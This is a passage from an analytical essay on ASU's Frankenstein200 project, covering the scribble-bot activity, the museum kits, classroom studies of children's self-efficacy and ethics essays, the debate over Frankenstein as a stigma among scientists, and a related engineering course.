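Finn called the scribbler one of his favorite activities in the ASU News article *ASU-developed children's game brings Frankenstein back to life, again*. Like Frankentoy, the scribbler had appeared at Emerge. ASU adapted the kit's version from an activity by the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago.

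The robot's body is a six-inch piece of foam pool noodle. The child fixes three or four thin markers around it with rubber bands, so that the tips extend past the bottom and act as legs, and then decorates it with googly eyes, feathers or stickers. A battery-powered toothbrush goes inside the noodle. Its head must vibrate rather than rotate, and the cheapest toothbrushes seem to work best. The child uncaps the markers, stands the robot on a sheet of paper in a tray and turns on the toothbrush. The vibration makes the robot skitter about, and the markers trace its path.

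NISE Network's *Facilitator Guide to Scribble Bot* had staff begin with the basic plot of *Frankenstein* and explain that Victor didn't think ahead to what his creature would do or how he would care for it. While the child was building, staff asked how to give the bot its own personality and abilities. Once it was moving, they asked what the child could change to make it move differently. A child who shifts a marker and tries again is doing a small experiment and learning that a maker can change how a machine behaves without controlling exactly where it goes.

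The next question was whether the robot is alive or only seems to be. NISE Network's visitor booklet, *Scribble Bot*, answers that the robot can move and make things but can't "grow, reproduce, or adapt to its environment" as a plant or animal can. Its next paragraph describes AI researchers as people who make machines that can reason and learn over time. A child could object that a machine that learns is adapting, at least a little, and so meets one of the three criteria.

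Staff also repeated the question from Emerge about who the artist was. The child chose the colors and placed the legs, but the robot drew the lines, without meaning anything by them.

Staff raised the question of blame last, returning to the novel to ask whether Victor was responsible for his creature's actions and what he should have done on learning that it had committed murder. The booklet includes the more general question of whether the inventor of a technology is responsible for what it does. Finn liked to apply the question to the toy itself, supposing that it drew on something important and caused a lot of damage. In their school sessions, Beard and colleagues made the case harder by asking children to imagine that the scribbler had turned on by itself. A child who leaves a running robot on someone's homework is obviously at fault. If the robot starts on its own, the child has to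 decide whether a maker should have foreseen that, and whether taking out the battery would have been a reasonable precaution.

The robot has a motor that shakes but no computer, program or sensors, so it contains no AI. Its link to AI is an analogy, which visitors met in the booklet and in conversation with staff. For longer sessions, the staff guide recommends videos on the Turing test, a test for telling people from computers, and on IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The guide suggests using the Watson video to discuss how a computer differs from a mechanical automaton.

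The analogy works well for authorship and blame, because the child has built something whose exact behavior nobody chose, but it leaves out learning. The child assembled the scribbler and can see every part, while a system that learns also depends on its data and users, so responsibility for what it does is harder to assign. Xavier's chatbot comes closer to this problem, and a child who did both activities would have had a better introduction to AI.

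NISE Network's *Facilitator Guide & Conversation Tips* told staff to ask open-ended questions and treat no answer as right or wrong, but the script was less neutral. Staff told visitors that Victor "didn't take responsibility" for his creature and then asked whether he was responsible for what it did, so most children would have guessed which answer the adult had in mind.

### Museums and homes

Museums and other organizations applied for free kits between April and June 2017, and more than 50 took part. NISE Network's *Frankenstein200 Project* lists the conditions. Each recipient had to hold a public event about Frankenstein in January 2018, the month of the bicentennial, and use the activities again in October, either in a new program or in an existing Halloween one. It also had to work with a library or community group to reach people museums tend to miss, file an online report by March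 1, and give ASU a telephone interview in November.

The kits arrived in October 2017 with posters, training videos and L.I.F.E. lab coats. At a workshop on October 19, staff went over the novel's plot, tried all seven activities and discussed how to train their own colleagues and volunteers. Starting in November, any other organization could download the materials for free and assemble its own kit.

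In an online session that December, *Learn More About the Frankenstein200 Project and Free Digital Resources*, Ostman, Colton and colleagues (2017) acknowledged a trade-off. A drop-in table could serve many people quickly, but unless the staff were good, it left little time for the context that makes a scribbling robot more than a toy. A one-hour workshop had room for history or a video but reached fewer visitors.

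Museums adapted the kit in different ways. The Perot Museum in Dallas used it at an adults-only evening with drinks, according to Nagy and Ostman in *Frankenstein200 Events*, and the McWane Science Center in Birmingham, Alabama, used iPads to sign visitors up for the online game. In Burlington, Vermont, visitors put their robots on one giant sheet of paper to make a shared drawing. When the battery packs for the dough creatures failed at the Arizona Science Center, staff powered the creatures with a battery from the Battery Stack activity, NISE Network reported.

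The team planned 30 more activities for families to do at home, such as making a mechanical hand from card, straws and string. Four of them were to produce a code that earned the player an achievement in the game, which was the most direct link between the physical and digital parts. People could do the activities without joining the game, and anyone who sent in a photograph of what they had made received a certificate.

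In May 2019 Finn said there were no plans to make and distribute more kits, though museums were free to build their own. The game has since gone offline, but the kit's instructions are still available to download.

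## What the studies found among children and scientists, 2018 to 2022

The NSF had paid for a game, a set of kits, and an experiment. The investigators expected children to benefit from following one story across several media, and in 2018 they tested this in Arizona at a public elementary school, a public middle school, and a K-8 charter school.

### Making things, playing the game, or both

At each school, Beard and colleagues divided the children into three groups. One made things such as scribbling robots, Frankentoys and simple circuits in a session led by a member of the research team. Another only played the online game about Tori Frankenstein's laboratory. The third did both, which the team called the transmedia condition. Every group took a test at the start and end of the week. To measure self-efficacy, the researchers wrote a short questionnaire based on guidelines by the psychologist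 Albert Bandura, whose theory they were using. They also measured creativity, interest in science, and science identity, which is roughly how far a child sees herself as the kind of person who does science.

In May 2019, before the analysis was finished, Beard told other educators in an online discussion that science self-efficacy had risen among the children who did both, and that the team was "very encouraged". He did not say how that rise compared with the change in the other two groups.

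Nagy, Mawasi and colleagues (2022) published the comparison three years later in the British Journal of Educational Technology. *Increasing learners' self-efficacy beliefs and curiosity through a Frankenstein-themed transmedia storytelling experience* reported on two classroom studies. They found statistically significant gains in science self-efficacy, creative self-efficacy and curiosity about science in all three groups. Beard's early report was therefore accurate about the combined group, but the children who did both gained no more than the others.

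A school or museum that has toothbrushes and a pool noodle for the hands-on activity can apparently skip the game, which is now offline, without any measurable loss. The result does not support the grant's hypothesis, because the case for transmedia depends on the parts working better together.

Nagy and colleagues suggest that following a story across several media may use up children's mental resources, and that some children are better than others at moving between media. Both are plausible guesses. Children who did both may instead have had less time for each part, because every group had only a school week. Combining the two may also help a little, but not enough for studies of this size to detect.

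The gains are harder to interpret than the comparison between groups. All three groups did some Frankenstein activity, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen over an ordinary week. Children may rate themselves higher the second time because the questions are familiar, because university visitors made the week more interesting, or because they can tell what the visitors hope to hear. The comparison between groups avoids most of these problems, but it found no difference.

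Nagy, Mawasi and Wylie (2020), in *Fostering science identity through transmedia storytelling*, did not find the same gain in science identity, as their survey data showed no statistically significant effect. They also reported that many participants could imagine themselves as scientists afterward. This is weaker evidence, because the game had cast its players as laboratory assistants and the team's writing exercise told children to imagine working as scientists.

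The grant's promised outcomes also included "feelings of efficacy" about the social questions that science raises, but the two kinds of self-efficacy in the 2022 paper concern science and creative work. A child can become more confident that she could build a robot without feeling more entitled to a say in what robots are for, which is the kind of confidence that matters to Guston's anticipatory governance.

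### What 108 children wrote

On the last day, the researchers asked the children for a short diary entry. In the *Journal of Science Education and Technology*, they compared 58 children from the hands-on group with 50 who played the game, leaving out those who did both. The hands-on group wrote as scientists whose great-great-great-great-grandfather was Victor Frankenstein. The game players wrote as scientists in Tori's laboratory, looking back on what had happened to Mya and Xavier. Both groups answered much the same questions about what they thought of Victor or Tori, what he or she had done well or badly, how they would avoid the same mistakes, and what responsibilities scientists have when they do an experiment.

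The researchers then counted how many essays raised each theme.

| Theme | Hands-on group (58 essays) | Game group (50 essays) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 41 | 19 |
| Caution | 38 | 21 |
| Consent | none reported | 26 |
| Responsibility | 21 | 16 |
| Truthfulness | none reported | 7 |
| Kindness | 2 | 7 |
| Respect | 3 | 5 |

About 71% of the hands-on group wrote about safety, compared with 38% of the game players. Just over half of the game players brought up consent. The researchers' explanation is that making an object leads children to think about what it might do, while watching characters treat one another badly leads them to think about how a scientist should behave.

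A simpler explanation is that the children wrote about what the adults had just given them. The game's plot centers on Tori experimenting on Mya without telling her. The players then got an essay prompt that reminded them of Mya, and they had to explain what Tori had done wrong. That would be hard to do without mentioning consent in some form. The hands-on group had to write about Victor, whose creature did not exist until the experiment was over and so could not have agreed to it.

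The hands-on group had also practiced talking about safety all week. After the children made a Frankentoy, their conversation sheet included a question about whether it could be dangerous. After they made a mechanical hand, the researchers asked how they would make sure that a real robot was not dangerous.

The essays do show that some children could state a general rule apart from the story. One sixth-grader wrote that you should not experiment on people unless they tell you it is all right. But the children wrote no essay at the start of the week, so nobody can tell whether this child learned the rule from Tori or already knew it. Most ten-year-olds have heard an adult say that experiments should be safe. The researchers acknowledge that they could not show any gain in knowledge of ethics without an earlier measure.

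Some of the counts are also uncertain. A second researcher coded 30 of the essays independently and disagreed with the first on seven. One child wrote that scientists should be friendly with their research subjects, and the two researchers could not decide whether this counted as kindness or respect. Such disagreements matter little for safety, where the gap between the groups is 22 essays, but they could easily change a count of two or three.

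The children also played under different conditions from those the game was designed for. The schools fitted a month-long serial into three or four sessions of 40 to 70 minutes. At the elementary school, the pupils played as a class, with a researcher in charge, and voted on each decision. This was a different activity from a child playing alone at a screen, though it may well have produced a better discussion.

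### Interviews with pupils, and the museums

In *Using Frankenstein-themed science activities for science ethics education*, Wylie, Mawasi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 pupils after they had done the activities. The pupils found it difficult to define science ethics in the abstract, but the researchers concluded that the activities had given them a variety of new ideas about the social and ethical side of scientific work. This difficulty supports Finn's preference for approaching ethics through a toy or a character, though 16 interviews held afterward cannot establish how much the pupils' thinking had changed. A later exploratory study, *The Chimera, the Robot Artist, and the Cardboard Hand* (2025), reached a similar conclusion about middle schoolers who did only hands-on activities.

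Beard and colleagues asked 105 pupils to rate the scribbling robot, an activity meant to introduce AI and robotics. The results were mixed. The pupils generally felt that it could teach them about science, engineering, responsibility, design and art, but they rated it as slightly more of an art activity than a science one.

During 2018 the researchers carried out observations and interviews at 17 of the museums that had received kits. They also studied how members of the public used the online game. They were still analyzing the data in May 2019, and the museum results do not seem to have been published since. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the project expected to reach most people at museums. A family at a busy drop-in table might have had only a few minutes, whereas pupils in the school study had several lessons led by a researcher and time to talk afterward.

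### Frankenstein as a stigma

The team was also interested in how the story affects scientists. In *Why Frankenstein is a Stigma Among Scientists*, Nagy, Wylie, Eschrich and Finn (2017) argue that the popular version of the tale has become a mark against people in certain fields. In that version, built up by films and retellings, an ambitious man works alone, makes something monstrous and loses control of it. The same NSF grant paid for the work.

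According to Nagy and colleagues, the Frankenstein label sticks best to research that creates, imitates or alters life, such as cloning, AI, robotics and gene therapy. It is easy to apply because it is widely understood. In one of their examples, neuroscientists warned people in an open letter about stimulating their own brains without medical supervision. The letter never mentioned Frankenstein, but the magazine Popular Science told its readers that Dr. Frankenstein had played with electrodes, adding, "Don't be that guy."

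The essay then describes a vicious circle. Scientists who expect the public to distrust them may avoid talking about their work. Outsiders notice the silence and suspect that the scientists have something to hide, which confirms the stereotype of the secretive researcher. But a scientist who tries to explain a controversial experiment may also give critics new material. As evidence, the essay cites a 1991 study in which many researchers who experimented on animals felt rejected and concealed what they did for a living.

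They recommend that scientists talk about their own lives, their motives and the ethical rules they follow, instead of merely trying to avoid trouble. They point to the gay rights movement, in which people changed public opinion partly by telling personal stories. They also suggest using other science fiction, such as *Star Trek* or *Black Mirror*, to start conversations.

"Stigma" may be too strong a word for this. One definition the essay quotes requires a loss of status and discrimination, and the authors acknowledge that the public trusts science highly as an institution. Animal researchers have faced real hostility, but a geneticist who puts up with Frankenstein jokes is not in the position of someone with a mental illness, a comparison the essay makes. It is also unclear how much of the distrust comes from the story. A person may oppose genetically modified crops because of who owns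 the seeds, and call them "Frankenfood" only because the word is convenient.

The essay also conflicts somewhat with the ideas of Guston, who did not co-write it. His approach treats public concerns as something researchers should take into account while they can still change course, whereas the essay mostly treats them as an image problem that better communication could fix. It softens this at the end, where it warns scientists against dismissing people's reactions as irrational and advises them to use the myth to understand why people worry.

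Martin Willis, a literary scholar at Cardiff University, objected to the essay's picture of scientists as victims of other people's metaphors. In *Scientific self-fashioning after Frankenstein* (2019), he collected 19th-century examples of scientists and doctors using the metaphor themselves. In 1828, ten years after the novel came out, the obstetrician James Blundell mentioned Frankenstein in a lecture while speculating about imitating the development of a fetus. The physicist John Tyndall used the story in 1867 to attack spiritualists. The biologist T. H. Huxley joked in 1883 that he and his colleagues, who were trying to give a new scientific institute a soul, might create something that would devour them. Some writers held Victor up as an ideal.

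Willis also complains that Nagy and colleagues never say who the "people" applying the stigma are, and that they treat these people as fundamentally stupid. The first complaint is fair, but the second goes too far. Nagy and colleagues say only that the public often lacks the knowledge to interpret complex theories, which is also true of most scientists outside their own fields. The historical examples are a stronger objection. If scientists have been calling one another Frankenstein for nearly two centuries, they are partly responsible for the label, and better communication with the public will not get rid of it.

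### Twelve scientists, and the objection about fear

Nagy, Wylie, Eschrich and Finn also interviewed twelve scientists who worked on biotechnology, robotics or AI to learn how the story affected the scientists' views of science and their own profession. They published the results in two papers, in 2018 and 2020.

The myth comes across more favorably in the interviews than in the essay. The researchers concluded that scientists use Victor as a reference point for unethical or dangerous work. Thinking about him could prepare them for ethical dilemmas and encourage them to be more open about their research. The story could also help them recognize what worries the public, and so offer a more hopeful account of their work.

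Interviews with twelve people who agreed to discuss Frankenstein cannot show how common these views are or whether anyone runs a laboratory differently as a result. Victor is also a very low standard. He robs graves, tells nobody what he is doing and runs away on the first night, so almost any scientist with colleagues and an ethics board can feel better than him. The researchers suggest that scientists who focus on their differences from Victor may avoid being labeled as dangerous, but this focus could also make them complacent about the ordinary ways careful people do harm.

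If the Frankenstein story harms scientists, why did the project spend years promoting it? Nagy and colleagues come closest to an answer in a footnote, where they say that they do not accept the popular reading and regard the novel as a more nuanced exploration of creativity and responsibility. They also cite the writer Jon Turney, who thought that nobody could get rid of the story now, even by trying. Together, these points make a reasonable case that, because the story will circulate anyway, it is better for people to discuss a thoughtful version than a crude one.

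The defense works well for the annotated novel but less well for the game. Some of the children who wrote diary entries called Tori "crazy" and "irresponsible", which is close to the mad scientist stereotype criticized in the essay. The essay also cites research showing that fiction affects people's judgments even when they know it is fiction, so by its own reasoning a villain like Tori could do some harm. But Mya and Xavier are also scientists, and both are decent and likable. The rise in curiosity and self-efficacy suggests that the game did not put children off science. The published results do not address whether it made them trust scientists less.

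### Engineering students in Virginia

Some evidence on older students comes from outside the team. Benjamin Laugelli teaches a four-week summer course on technology and the Frankenstein myth to engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The students spend two weeks on the novel and two on later works such as *Jurassic Park* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and write a research paper on a technology that divides the public. In *Frankenstein Lives! Teaching Mary Shelley's Novel in the Engineering Classroom*, Laugelli (2024) analyzed written responses from 19 of the 22 students at the end of the 2023 course.

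Eleven of the nineteen students said they would think harder about the consequences of their work. Seven wanted to consider more points of view, and seven wrote about the danger of "technical sweetness", the pleasure of a neat solution. That idea came from Heather Douglas's essay in the project's annotated edition, so the project's work had plainly reached future engineers. Only four students wrote about taking responsibility for what they make, and three about care, the theme that mattered most to Guston and Finn. One student concluded that Victor should never have created life, the reading the project's leaders rejected.

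The course also taught the philosopher Martijntje Smits's theory that people find a technology monstrous when it mixes categories they keep apart, such as human and machine. Eleven students mentioned the theory. Several liked it as a way to understand people who disagreed with them, but one wrote about learning how to "convince or alter society" so that it would accept a technology. This was the opposite of Guston's aim, which was to give the public some influence over engineers.

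Laugelli's evidence has much the same weakness as the children's essays. He asked the students how "Shelley's cautionary tale" had affected their approach to engineering, which assumed that it had and told them what kind of story it was. The students were writing for their own teacher, and he had no earlier reflections to compare with these.

Laugelli also describes a less successful attempt at another university, where instructors added the novel to an introductory mechanical engineering course. Several students said they didn't enjoy it or see much relevance to engineering. Laugelli took this as a reason to connect the book closely with engineering work. At the end of that course, 59% of the students surveyed agreed that *Frankenstein* had expanded their understanding of ethics, but only 11% said they had read all of it. Students may have learned from the class discussions without finishing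 the book, or they may tend to say yes when a teacher asks whether a book has helped them.
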